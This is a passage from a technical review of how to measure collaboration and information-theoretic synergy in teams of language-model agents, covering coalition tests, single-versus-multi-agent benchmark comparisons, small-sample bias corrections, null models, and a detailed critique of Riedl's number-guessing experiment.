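| Two see the same bit, the third another | 0.693 | 0.693 (the copies) | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| A different bit each, wrong 10% of the time | 0.368 | – | 0.638 | 1.104 |
| XOR control, two agents | 0 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.693 |

The first four rows passed the test for diminishing returns, since the largest violation was 0.019 nats and Qian had allowed up to 0.03 for noise. When each agent held a different bit, each added 0.693 nats regardless of which other agents were present. A second copy of the same bit added nothing.

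But part of the diminishing returns came from the model's mistakes. In the second row, any two agents already determine the world, so a third should add nothing, but adding it lowered the coalition's value by 0.31 nats. In the fourth row, three unreliable sensors on three separate bits should be worth three times as much as one, but the coalition achieved little more than half of that. Diminishing returns can come from signals that overlap or from signals that the model fails to combine, and a submodularity test does not distinguish between the two.

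The XOR control tested whether the method could detect the opposite pattern. One agent saw a random coin flip, and the other saw the XOR of that flip with the bit to be predicted. Each signal alone gave no information about the bit, so both agents gave equal odds. When shown both signals, the model reached 0.621 nats, which is 90% of the ideal 0.693 and well above the pass mark of 0.347. Multiplying the two agents' separate probabilities, a common way to combine forecasts, gave exactly zero nats.

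A "coalition" in these tests was a single copy of the model that read all its members' signals. Qian chose this design before the runs because multiplying individual forecasts cannot reveal an XOR. The result therefore shows that the model can work out a joint bit when given both halves. The experiment did not test whether agents can recognise which observations matter, pass them on and believe them, as members of a real team must.

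Qian did let agents interact in a betting market, where three agents saw the same bit through sensors of different quality. The agent with the clean sensor ended with at least 99.9% of the wealth in all five runs. Since one agent's winnings were another's losses, the final wealth shows which agent knew most, not what the group could do. A separate experiment, on how populations of agents respond to incentives, never reached the conditions its theory assumes. Under rules fixed in advance, the whole study therefore counted as inconclusive, even though the coalition tests passed.

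### One agent or several?

Many experiments compare only the full group with a single agent and don't test subsets of the group. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) is a large controlled comparison of this kind. Its preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), contains most of the details. It covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

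Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked separately and an aggregator joined their outputs without checking or voting. Centralised teams had an orchestrator that divided the work and reviewed the results. Members of decentralised teams debated as equals, and hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with messages between members. Prompts and tools stayed the same, and the single agent got extra rounds of reasoning to roughly match the teams' total budget, but the teams still took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns.

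| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
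| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent, so +80.8% in financial analysis means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. Across all benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3%. Financial analysis divides easily because one agent could read the news, another company filings, and a third assess operations. In PlanCraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients and crafted the item. A team spread these few steps over several agents and used up its budget on messages.

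Kim and colleagues also report that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, but their regression only partly supports this threshold. They derive it from a term that measures how the effect of adding agents changes with the single agent's score. That term is significant in the basic analysis (p = 0.004), but not once they account for all the data coming from six benchmarks. The term that remains significant is the single agent's score itself, which mainly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easier for teams.

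Some averages in the table also conflict with the threshold. The best team gained slightly on office tasks, where the single agent scored well above 45%, and most teams failed to gain on command-line tasks, where it scored below 45%. On Kim and colleagues' two validation benchmarks, the rule was right for 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, though each score came from only 20 tasks. In the published version, they call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

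Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, independently tested whether the gain falls as models improve. They ran about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations, with equal limits on the tokens that teams and single agents could generate. They estimated a slope of −0.41, with a 95% interval from −1.51 to +0.68, so they could not establish whether the gain falls. They still recommend a single agent as the default for this kind of work unless a team has performed better on it at equal cost.

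In some settings, performance peaks at a particular group size. In *MECoBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated physical environments, performance rose and then fell as the team grew from one agent to five under a fixed budget of steps. Kim and colleagues found that the best group size for Gemini 2.0 Flash was seven.

### What outcomes can and cannot establish

The outcome-based approach has two advantages over information measures. It uses direct interventions, so a gain under matched conditions is an effect of the group's organisation rather than a correlation in logged data. It also measures competence, which is usually what people want to know about a group.

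Measuring what coalitions achieve also captures gains that an analysis of the agents' inputs would miss. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if every agent receives the same evidence, exchanging messages cannot add information about the answer. Yet the five-way vote in Choi and colleagues' study raised accuracy by almost 8 points with identical questions. Mutual information does not account for how hard it is to work out an answer from the evidence. Models do not extract everything their input contains, and extra computation recovers some of what they missed.

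However, these experiments take a lot of computation. Ten agents form 1,024 coalitions, counting the empty one, and 20 agents form more than a million. Scoring only pairs against the full group of ten takes 56 coalitions, each with many runs. If each coalition in the bug-fixing example attempts 100 different bugs, the 95% margin of error on the interaction score is about 14 points. With 20 bugs each, it is about 32 points, too wide to detect the example's 20-point interaction. Weinberg samples coalitions at random to reduce the computation, but tested this only where there were four or eight coalitions in total.

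The results also depend on the task as much as on the group. Centralised teams did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis and 50.3% worse at planning. A group that scores low on the chosen benchmark may still have abilities that the benchmark did not test.

In a network where different companies run the agents, an experimenter may be unable to remove one and start again. Replaying old logs without that agent would fail for the same reason as Russo's replays, because recorded agents cannot react. Other tasks have no single-agent baseline, for instance because they need access rights that no one agent may hold, or more material than one agent can read. If the solo score is zero, Fan and colleagues' ratio is undefined and the team gain equals the group's score. This shows that the group can do something its members cannot do alone, but gives no scale for comparing such groups.

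Supporters of information-theoretic measures mainly reply that a gain does not show why the group did better. Fan and colleagues make a similar criticism of ordinary task scores, which mix the effects of collaboration with those of extra resources. Even with equal budgets, the same gain could come from pooling separate facts, catching one another's errors or combining clues that mean nothing alone. In each case, the group would be affected differently if a member left or an operator restricted communication. Interaction scores narrow the possibilities, but as the split answer shows, they can be positive without any synergy.

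Qian's sensor test supports the reply. The three agents achieved 0.638 nats, and the problem with that result is visible only when it is compared with the 1.104 nats their signals contained. The model failed to use over 40% of the available information. Kim and colleagues also found some explanatory value in an information measure. They estimated how much communication reduced a team's uncertainty about the task. The correlation between this reduction and the teams' advantage was 0.71 in financial analysis and office work, but only 0.18 in PlanCraft, which was not significant. Their measure doesn't separate synergy from a fact that one agent passes to another, so it can't show which kind of information produced the gain.

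## Getting a trustworthy number from agents' logs

Information measures can distinguish synergy from one agent passing a fact to another, but only if the analyst knows the probabilities. In the small examples so far, the rules determined them. For a real team, the analyst has to estimate them from a log, and if the log is short, the estimated synergy can be large even when the agents ignore one another.

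### From log entries to a synergy value

For example, Riedl tests for emergence capacity in a guessing game where ten agents try to make their guesses add up to a hidden number. The test works as follows.

1. Choose the parts, the target and the time lag. The parts are two agents, the target is their joint next state, and the lag is one round, because an overreaction to "too high" shows up in the very next guess.
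2. Sort the values into categories. Each guess becomes a deviation from an equal share of the hidden number, and each deviation becomes "low" or "high".
3. Count the combinations. Two agents with two categories each have four joint states in the present round and four in the next, so every step from one round to the next adds one count to a table of 16 cells.
4. Turn the counts into probabilities, calculate the mutual informations and apply a redundancy measure to get the synergy. The median over the 45 pairs gives the group's value.
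5. Correct for the small number of rounds.
6. Repeat the calculation on data without coordination and compare the results.

For step 4, Riedl's main analysis uses the Williams-Beer redundancy measure, with minimum mutual information (MMI) as a check. He calls MMI conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy. But a higher redundancy estimate also raises the synergy estimate, so MMI is the least conservative choice.

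Step 1 is harder when agents talk to one another. Suppose every agent reads a shared transcript. If the analyst defines an agent's state as everything in its context, each state includes the whole transcript, so none of the information in the transcript can be synergistic. If the analyst counts only the agent's latest message as its state, the same team can show a lot of synergy.

The analyst must also leave out variables that are calculated from other variables. In *Bias in O-Information Estimation*, Gehlen, Li and colleagues (2024) searched Finnish health data for synergistic groups of three variables. Eighteen of the 20 highest-scoring groups contained a ratio, such as the share of one type of fat in a total. A ratio depends on both its inputs, so the synergy came from the calculation rather than from biology. An agent log that records messages, tokens and tokens per message would produce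 the same kind of result.

Sorting values into categories can create synergy too. Suppose agent A guesses 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal chance, and the team succeeds if the guess is 2 or 3. Agent B records only whether A's guess was even. A's guess alone determines success, so there is no synergy. If the analyst sorts the guesses into "low" (1 or 2) and "high" (3 or 4), each category contains one successful and one unsuccessful guess. A's category alone then reveals nothing about success, and neither does B's record. Together they determine it, so the sorting has turned 1 bit of unique information into 1 bit of synergy.

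Riedl sets the boundary between "low" and "high" so that each category contains about the same number of values. This uses the data efficiently, but "high" then means high compared with the other recorded values, not above an equal share. If the analyst sets the boundary separately for each agent, an agent that contributes too much in every round has half its guesses labelled "low". Riedl acknowledges that two categories may inflate synergy and repeats his analysis with three, but three categories need far more data.

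### Too many cells, too few rounds

Small samples can make unrelated variables appear to share information. Suppose two people in different cities each toss a coin twice. A quarter of the time, both get one head and one tail, so one coin seems to predict the other perfectly. The estimated mutual information is then 1 bit, and in all other cases it is 0. The average estimate is therefore 0.25 bits, although the true value is 0.

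The inflation arises because a small sample misses rare outcomes, which makes variables look less uncertain than they are. For a variable with K possible values and N observations, the standard first-order formula puts the shortfall in entropy at (K − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits. Mutual information equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y). The joint entropy has the most possible values and so the largest shortfall, which makes the mutual information too high by about

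(K_XY − K_X − K_Y + 1) / (2N ln 2).

For two agents with two categories each, a 15-step log inflates the estimate of the pair's information about its joint future by (16 − 4 − 4 + 1) / (30 × 0.693) = 0.43 bits, and that information can be at most 2 bits. With three categories, the table of current and future joint states has 81 cells, and the formula gives an inflation of 3.08 bits out of a possible 3.17. The formula is valid only when every outcome occurs many times, so the second figure is unreliable except as a sign that 15 steps are far too few.

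| A pair and its joint future, 15 steps | Two categories | Three categories |
|---|---|---|
| Cells in the table | 16 | 81 |
| Maximum mutual information | 2 bits | 3.17 bits |
| Inflation by the first-order formula | 0.43 bits | 3.08 bits |
| Weight of the artificial counts in Jeffreys smoothing | 35% | 73% |
| Steps needed under the rule of Lorenz and colleagues | 64 | 324 |

Most of the inflation ends up in the synergy. The table of one agent's present state against the pair's next state has only 8 cells, so the formula gives 0.14 bits of inflation for each agent alone. Under MMI, synergy is the pair's information minus the information from its more informative member, which leaves roughly 0.29 bits of spurious synergy. The interaction information, the lower bound on synergy, is also about 0.14 bits too high.

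In *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) found the same imbalance in simulations of neurons. With N samples, S categories for the target and R for each source, the bias in synergy grows in proportion to S × R² / N, and the bias in redundancy at most in proportion to S × R / N. In some of their simulations, redundancy was truly larger than synergy, but the uncorrected estimates reversed the order.

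The practical criterion, Ψ, errs in the opposite direction because it subtracts a separate mutual information for each agent, and sampling inflates every one. With ten agents, two categories and 15 steps, the formula gives an inflation of 0.05 bits for the macro signal's information about its own future and 0.48 bits for the sum over agents, so Ψ comes out about 0.43 bits too low.

Averaging over the 200 groups that Riedl ran in each condition reduces random error, but every group's estimate still contains the same kind of bias. Pooling all the steps into one table would give thousands of observations, but would require assuming that every group follows the same probabilities. If two agents both guess high throughout half of the groups and both guess low throughout the other half, the pooled table shows a perfect correlation that does not exist within any group.

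Consecutive rounds are also not independent observations. If an agent keeps each guess for five rounds, 15 rounds provide only about three independent observations. The same caution applies to the schooling fish that Sas and colleagues analysed, because a fish hardly moves between frames. At 20 frames per second, a camera records 10,000 frames in little more than eight minutes.

### Corrections for small samples

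The Miller-Madow correction uses the first-order formula to estimate how much each entropy falls short, then adds that amount back. The analyst has to decide which cells to count. Counting only cells that occur in the data is common, because nobody knows which of the others are possible. But 15 steps can fill at most 15 of the 81 cells in the three-category table. If they fill 15 different cells and all nine joint states appear in both the present and the next round, the formula estimates the bias in the mutual information as (15 − 9 − 9 + 1) / (30 × 0.693), or about −0.1 bits. The correction would then raise the mutual information slightly, whereas counting all 81 cells would lower it by 3.08 bits.

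Jeffreys smoothing, which Riedl uses in his main analysis, adds half a count to every cell before probabilities are calculated, so no cell has a probability of zero. For 16 cells this adds 8 artificial counts to the 15 real ones, and for 81 cells it adds 40.5. The artificial counts pull the estimate towards zero because they are spread evenly, and in an even distribution the present carries no information about the future.

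Smoothing can greatly reduce the estimated mutual information. Suppose that in 16 steps, each of the pair's four states occurs four times and always leads to its own distinct next state. Without smoothing, the mutual information is 2 bits. Adding 0.5 to each cell's count gives the four occupied cells a probability of 4.5/24 each and the twelve empty cells 0.5/24 each, which lowers the mutual information to 0.79 bits. If the relationship is deterministic, smoothing has removed more than half of the true mutual information. It is still fair to compare groups with shuffled data smoothed the same way, but the smoothed value in bits is a poor estimate of the agents' synergy.

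Lorenz and colleagues tested two corrections for the decomposition itself. One recalculates synergy on half and on a quarter of the data, then extrapolates the trend to an infinitely long log. The other shuffles the pairing between sources and target, which removes all real information, and subtracts whatever synergy remains. Both worked well when the number of observations exceeded 4 × S × R × R, where S is the number of possible target states and R is the number of possible states of each source. If the sources are two agents and the target is their joint future, this requires more than 64 steps with two categories per agent and more than 324 with three. Above that limit, extrapolation usually overestimates synergy slightly and shuffling usually underestimates it slightly, so reporting both gives a rough range. A weighted combination of the two often worked with less data. The tests used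 simulated neurons and brain recordings. A 15-step log from a team of agents would still be a severe test, since a quarter of it is three or four steps.

Estimates of O-information, the net balance of redundancy and synergy, are also biased in finite samples. Gehlen and colleagues simulated three independent variables, for which the true value is zero. With 50 categories per variable and 10,000 observations, the average estimate was −3.11 bits, closer to the synergistic extreme of −5.64 than to zero. In simulations that matched the Finnish data, with 1,684 people and ten categories per variable, the estimate was −0.38 bits even though there were more people than possible combinations. The Miller-Madow correction brought the estimate to −0.14 bits.

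The size and direction of the bias depend on how the variables are actually related. The bias makes independent variables look synergistic and understates the synergy of fully synergistic ones. Gehlen and colleagues therefore recommend simulating independent variables with the same sample size and number of categories as the data, even if the estimate has been corrected. For three agents and 15 rounds, the first-order formula gives a bias towards synergy of 0.05 bits with two categories and 0.38 bits with three.

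### What each null model preserves and destroys

Corrections deal only with chance patterns in small samples. An analyst also needs a null model to account for real patterns that arise without coordination, such as those produced by agents that never change their guesses. The result means little to anyone who doesn't know which features of the log the null model keeps.

| Null model | Preserves | Destroys | What can beat it without coordination |
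|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle agents within each round | The guesses and the total in every round | Which agent made which guess | Stable individual habits |
| Shuffle blocks of rounds, all agents together | Who guessed what in each round, and the order within a block | The order of the blocks | Persistence and gradual trends |
| Shift each agent's record in time separately | Each agent's own sequence of guesses | Alignment between agents | Shared prompts and feedback |
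| Simulate agents that do not coordinate | The task and the programmed strategy | Everything else about the real agents | Habits that the simulated agents lack |

Riedl uses shuffles within rounds, shuffles over time and simulated agents. The main text describes the shuffle over time as shifts that keep each agent's own dynamics but disrupt the alignment between agents, while the appendix describes it as moving blocks of rounds for all agents together. These two procedures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same log.

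Suppose two agents ignore each other and usually repeat their previous guess. If the analyst shuffles the log in two-round blocks, keeping both agents' guesses together, only about half of the original round-to-round transitions remain, so the shuffled data contain less persistence than the real log. The Williams-Beer measure and MMI both count the persistence of independent agents as synergy, so the real log scores higher than the shuffled data even though the agents never coordinated. If the analyst instead shifts each agent's record in time separately, the persistence stays almost intact and the difference largely disappears.

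Riedl guards against this by removing a straight-line time trend from each agent's guesses before shuffling. He also simulates agents that all follow the same deterministic search, always guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. They swing between too high and too low, and succeed only when the hidden number is divisible by the size of the group. He then subtracts their behaviour from the real agents'. This is a better comparison than a shuffle because it removes a pattern specific to the task. With three categories, the choice of comparison changes which groups show synergy. But the simulated agents are all alike, whereas real language-model agents may have individual habits without coordinating.

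A closer control would use the same models and prompts but give all ten agents the feedback that another group received for the same hidden number. The agents would still share a model, a prompt and a stream of feedback, but they could no longer influence one another through the total. Any remaining synergy would have to come from what they share or from their separate habits.

Riedl corrects each observed value by subtracting the median of the shuffled values. The result is the excess over the null model, not an estimate of synergy in bits. The difference matters most for Ψ. A macro signal with two categories has at most 1 bit of information about its future, so Ψ cannot exceed 1. The largest corrected value in Riedl's robustness checks is 4.88, most of which must come from subtracting a strongly negative null value. Very short runs are the likely cause, because with only two or three steps,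 each of the ten agents appears to predict the total. Riedl tests the corrected values with a rank-based method, which limits the influence of such extremes. But the proof that a positive Ψ implies causal emergence is about the true value of Ψ, and it applies to a corrected value only if the true Ψ of the shuffled data is zero.

He also calculates how often shuffled data match or exceed each group's observed value, and combines these probabilities across groups with Fisher's method. A significant combined result shows that the null model fails for at least one group, but not necessarily for most.

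Comparing groups requires a further adjustment, because agents whose guesses vary more have more entropy, so their synergy, redundancy and other information measures can be larger. Analysts often divide these measures by the target's entropy or by the total mutual information. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024) argue in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* that this is not enough, and propose a non-linear rescaling based on null models that also provides a significance test.

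### Complications with language-model agents

Riedl's agents produce whole numbers, but most teams of language-model agents produce text. An analyst could label each message as a proposal, a question, an objection, an agreement or a report. With five labels, the table for a pair of agents and their joint future already has 625 cells, and the rule of Lorenz and colleagues requires more than 2,500 steps. If another language model assigns the labels, the analyst should give it each message separately. A labeller that reads the whole conversation might label a vague message an objection because of what another agent wrote next, and the analysis would then detect a dependence that the labeller created.

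Messages can be turned into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. This avoids labeling the messages but usually requires an assumption about how the numbers are distributed. For Gaussian variables, Lorenz and colleagues recommend more than 12 observations for every dimension of a variable. An embedding with 1,000 dimensions would therefore need more than 12,000 messages, and it may still not be Gaussian. Compressing embeddings to a few dimensions first reduces the number of messages needed, but the analyst has to justify what the compression discards.

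Agents that share a base model or a prompt can behave alike without influencing one another. In Riedl's control condition, every agent received the same instruction to guess the midpoint of the remaining range, and the same feedback after each round. Common causes like these mostly produce redundancy, but they can also produce synergy. Suppose a developer's script gives one agent a random bit and another agent the XOR of that bit with the correct answer. If both agents repeat what they received, the log has 1 bit of synergy about the answer, all of it from the prompts. Riedl and Rosas list shared experimental cues among the explanations that an analyst should exclude. To exclude them, the analyst needs a record of every prompt and, preferably, an experiment that varies the prompts independently.

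Membership can change during a run, for example when an agent starts helpers and closes them once they finish. The formulas require a value for every source at every step. Keeping only the steps when both agents in a pair were present loses data and may leave an unusual part of the run. Using one variable per role, such as planner or reviewer, gives longer records but mixes different agents in the same variable, which can create the same false correlations as pooling groups. A macro signal that adds up the members' contributions will jump whenever an agent joins, even if the other members' behavior stays the same.

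The probabilities may also change over time. Suppose two agents each follow their own schedule. One guesses high in the first half of a run and low in the second, while the other guesses high in the first and last quarters and low in between. In a long run, their joint state almost always predicts their joint next state, and MMI gives close to 1 bit of synergy. Removing a straight-line trend helps with the first agent but not with the second, whose guesses fall and then rise again.

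In Riedl's game, a group stops when it succeeds, so successful groups have shorter logs, which increase sampling bias, while struggling groups have more time to develop coordination. Riedl repeats his analysis using only the first 10 or 15 rounds. About 23% of groups finished before round 10, so for his analysis of performance he gives more weight to groups whose hidden numbers were similar in difficulty to those of the missing groups. This adjustment is sensible but works only if difficulty accounts for whatever made the missing groups different.

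An experimenter can rerun a team of software agents from the same starting point, which isn't possible with fish or neurons. With the hidden number and prompts held fixed, 200 runs would give 200 independent observations of the step from round 5 to round 6. That is more than the 64 needed for two categories, and the probabilities don't have to stay constant from round to round. Runs that end before round 6 would still be missing from the data.

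### The reporting checklist

Riedl and Rosas propose a checklist of 14 items for any claim of synergy or emergence.

- On the claim itself, researchers should state the exact quantity and its sign convention, how many parts the analysis can detect acting together, whether the evidence is observational or experimental, and which systems and tasks the claim covers.
- For the parts, the target, the time lag and the redundancy measure, they should explain the choice and report at least one alternative. They should also describe how they estimated the probabilities, including the number of observations relative to the number of possible states and any correction for bias.
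- They should state what the null model preserves and destroys, and report the total information next to any net balance such as O-information or Ψ. They should also respect the limits on what the sign of Ψ can show.
- They should show that their software gives the right answers for cases with known values, including XOR, copies, the AND gate and the case where each source holds a different bit, and should publish the code, software versions, random seeds and sample counts.

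Riedl and Rosas present these as questions researchers should be able to answer about a claim, rather than conditions the claim must meet, and they accept exceptions if researchers give reasons. The checklist sets no minimum sample size and does not require a control with the same models and prompts. It would still rule out presenting a positive Ψ as evidence of coordination without a null model, or reporting a synergy value from 15 rounds and three categories without mentioning the 81 cells. Researchers would need to change the synergy in an experiment before claiming that it caused a team's success, because a correlation in the log would not be enough.

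Riedl's own checks are weak on the item about redundancy measures, which requires a second measure from a different family that can disagree with the first. Riedl used the Williams-Beer measure and MMI. These can disagree in general, but both count persistence as synergy, so agreement between them cannot rule out persistence as the explanation. The measure of Bertschinger and colleagues does not count persistence as synergy, so repeating the analysis with it would be a more informative check.

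## Experiments on groups of language-model agents

The guessing game in Riedl's study is still the main test of the synergy school's measures on language-model agents. Riedl released the study in October 2025, and it appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The game is the only multi-agent experiment that Riedl and Rosas work through in arguing for a synergy standard, and nobody seems to have replicated it independently.

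### The game and its three prompts

Robert Goldstone and colleagues designed the game for people, who solve it reliably by taking on different roles. In the version for language models, each agent names a whole number from 0 to 50. On the study's project page, Riedl gives the example of ten agents and a hidden number of 55. If every agent guesses 5, the total is 50, and if every agent guesses 6, it is 60, so they need a mix, such as five 5s and five 6s. During a game, an agent learns about the others only through the feedback "too high" or "too low", which carries at most 1 bit per round.

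Riedl first ran 7,150 games with GPT-4.1, using groups of 3 to 15 agents and temperatures from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about 50%, presumably because randomness keeps identical agents from all acting the same way. For the main experiment, he ran 200 groups of ten agents in each of three conditions, all at a temperature of 1.

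- In the plain condition, the prompt contains the rules, the agent's own past guesses with the feedback, and advice to guess the midpoint of the range that is still open.
- The persona condition adds a short character description from a pool of 20, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music.
- The theory-of-mind condition adds a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might guess, which roles they might be playing, and how to complement them. (Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others think.)

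The last prompt describes the behaviour the study was designed to detect. If agents in this condition take complementary roles, they have followed an instruction without seeing one another, which is less surprising than taking such roles unprompted. No condition included the instruction without personas, so the experiment cannot show the effect of the instruction alone.

The agents' recorded reasoning raises a further doubt, because it shows that at least some agents were thinking about the others but misunderstood how their guesses combined. One agent expected its colleagues to guess 8 and 10 so that together "we'll box in this mystery number". The game adds up the guesses, whereas this plan would make sense if each agent were trying to hit the number itself.

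### Results by condition

Besides the practical criterion and emergence capacity, Riedl measures how well three agents together predict the group's next error V′:

I₃ = I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xₖ; V′).

He also calculates what the third agent adds to the most informative pair:

G₃ = I₃ − max{I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ; V′), I(Xᵢ, Xₖ; V′), I(Xⱼ, Xₖ; V′)}.

A group's score is the median over all triplets of its agents, and a group of ten has 120 triplets. G₃ can be positive without synergy, because a third agent with unique information about the error would also raise it.

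The remaining test checks for stable differences between agents and does not use information theory. It compares a statistical model in which all members of a group behave alike with models in which each member has its own average contribution, or its own rate of change over the rounds. A group counts as differentiated if either addition significantly improves the fit.

| GPT-4.1, two categories | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
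|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion above null model (p) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Emergence capacity, groups passing individually | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Emergence capacity above null model (p) | Significant | Significant | 0.099 |
| Triplet information I₃ above null model (p) | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Gain of triplets over pairs, G₃ | Small, p = 0.026 | About 0 | About 0 |
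| Differentiated agents | Fewest groups | More | Most |

Riedl concludes that groups in all three conditions are capable of emergence, but that only the theory-of-mind prompt makes them integrated units. He argues that agents in the plain and persona conditions show synergy that is not directed at the goal. The theory-of-mind groups have more differentiated members whose states also predict the group's error. Because a third agent adds almost no information beyond the best pair, he describes their collective state as robust but "informationally redundant".

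The theory-of-mind prompt clearly raised I₃, which does not separate synergy from redundancy. In the table, the evidence for both emergence measures is weakest in that condition, and the share of groups with significant emergence capacity is less than half that in the persona condition. Later accounts describe the study less carefully. Riedl and Rosas write that the prompt shifts coordination "toward synergy dominance", and Riedl's project page describes both emergence measures as significantly elevated in the theory-of-mind condition.

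Riedl found no link between any particular persona and a group's success, synergy or redundancy. Groups with more varied personas did no better than groups with similar ones.

### Fewer passes than chance would give

If there were no effect, about 5% of groups should pass a test at the 5% level by chance. Only about 3.5% of the 600 groups passed on the practical criterion, yet Riedl reports p-values below 10⁻¹⁶ when he pools the groups, both overall and within each condition. These figures can both be correct only if the individual p-values have an unusual distribution.

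Each group's p-value usually comes from 200 shuffled logs. Fisher's method pools these p-values by summing −2 ln p over the groups. If there is no effect, each group adds 2 on average, so the sum for the 200 groups in a condition is about 400. A pooled p-value below 10⁻¹⁶ requires a sum of about 680.

If 3.5% of all groups passed, at least one condition had no more than 7 passing groups out of 200. The smallest possible p-value, when the real log counts as one of the arrangements, is 1/201, which adds 10.6 to the pooled statistic. The 7 groups therefore add at most 74, and the other 193 must add more than 600, although all their p-values are above 0.05. Even if those 193 p-values were spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.5, they would add only about 555, and the pooled p-value would be roughly 10⁻¹², which is still not small enough.

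The treatment of zeros could explain the discrepancy. If no shuffled log matches the real one and the software records a p-value of 0, its logarithm is infinite, and one such group makes the pooled p-value 0 regardless of the other groups' results. Replacing each zero with a tiny number such as 10⁻¹⁶ has almost the same effect, since seven of these would add more than 500 to the pooled statistic.

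Another possibility is that most groups did score moderately above their shuffled logs. This has some support, since more than three quarters of groups scored above their median shuffle before Riedl removed time trends. But if the scores were normally distributed, a shift of that size would put about 17% of groups past the 5% level. Riedl reports neither the distribution of the p-values nor how he handled zeros, so the pooled result deserves little weight until someone checks both in his published replication code.

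In groups of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, 3.3% passed, and the same pooled test gave a p-value of 1. This shows that the pooled result depends little on the share of groups that pass.

The practical criterion is also supported by a rank test, which does not pool p-values. This test, reported in the first row of the table, checks whether the corrected values tend to be above zero. Removing the time trends left a median excess of 0.07 bits. Emergence capacity has stronger support in individual groups, since 32% of them passed, more than six times the chance rate. The rate was still 20% with minimum mutual information (MMI) and a different correction for small samples. These groups differ from their shuffled logs, but independent agents that tend to repeat their guesses can also differ from theirs.

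### Oscillation and the two-round shuffle

Riedl describes the plain and persona groups as chaotic because their I₃ does not exceed the null model. He likens them to a gas and the theory-of-mind groups to a system that has settled into a "deep basin of attraction", but the comparison with the null model does not justify this contrast.

The null value for each measure comes from shuffling each log in blocks of two rounds. If a group alternates perfectly between too high and too low, every block is "high, low", so shuffling the blocks leaves the log unchanged and the excess over the null value is exactly zero for every measure. This perfectly predictable group therefore scores the same as one that guesses at random. Groups in this game typically fail by swinging back and forth, so an I₃ near the null value is not evidence of chaos.

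The high value in the theory-of-mind condition shows a pattern that lasts longer than two rounds. Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so the prompt must have caused the difference. But the pattern could come from a slower oscillation, with several rounds too high followed by several too low, or from agents holding their guesses for longer. To establish a basin of attraction, an experimenter would have to disturb a settled group, for example by replacing one agent's guess for a few rounds, and see whether the total returns to its earlier value.

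The time lag matters for the same reason. Riedl measures prediction one round ahead, which suits the two-round swing. Riedl and Rosas now ask researchers to report at least one other lag. In this game, a lag of two or three rounds would help distinguish slow oscillation from settling.

### When the verdict reverses

The practical criterion stayed significant in all three conditions with three categories of guesses instead of two. The result for emergence capacity depended on which kind of behaviour Riedl removed before the comparison.

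| Emergence capacity, three categories (p) | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| After removing a straight-line time trend | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| After subtracting simulated agents that do not coordinate | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

The two rows lead to opposite conclusions in every column. Riedl prefers the second row and attributes the 0.991 to sparse data. Preferring a null model built for the task is reasonable, but the second row implies that the plain and persona groups show no synergy beyond following the feedback. This contradicts the claim that all three conditions show such synergy.

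The tests are also one-sided, so a p-value of 0.999 means that the corrected values lie well below zero. Tested in the other direction, the plain groups would have significantly less synergy than their shuffled logs (p ≈ 0.001). An independent group should score about the same as its shuffled log, so this deficit suggests that the correction may itself introduce a bias. The p-value of 0.025 for the theory-of-mind groups comes from the same procedure and would not be significant after a standard adjustment for testing three conditions.

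Riedl also repeated the practical criterion on early rounds only. Up to round 15, about 5% of groups passed individually, which is the rate expected by chance. The pooled p-values were 0.001 for the plain condition, 0.059 for persona and 0.0004 for theory of mind. Up to round 10, only the theory-of-mind condition was significant (p = 0.028). He takes this as further evidence that the prompt matters. The early analysis compares groups more fairly, but ten rounds contain only nine round-to-round steps, and the practical criterion requires estimating eleven separate mutual informations from them.

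### Did coordination help the groups win?

With GPT-4.1, success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. The theory-of-mind prompt may have changed the groups' internal dynamics, but it did not noticeably raise their success rate.

Riedl therefore tested whether synergy and redundancy in the first ten rounds predicted success within conditions. Neither did so alone, but their interaction did (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014). Each additional unit of redundancy multiplies the odds ratio for a unit of synergy by about 1.27 (e^0.24), and vice versa. He interprets redundancy as agreement on the goal and synergy as complementary contributions, and concludes that groups need both, as research on human teams has found.

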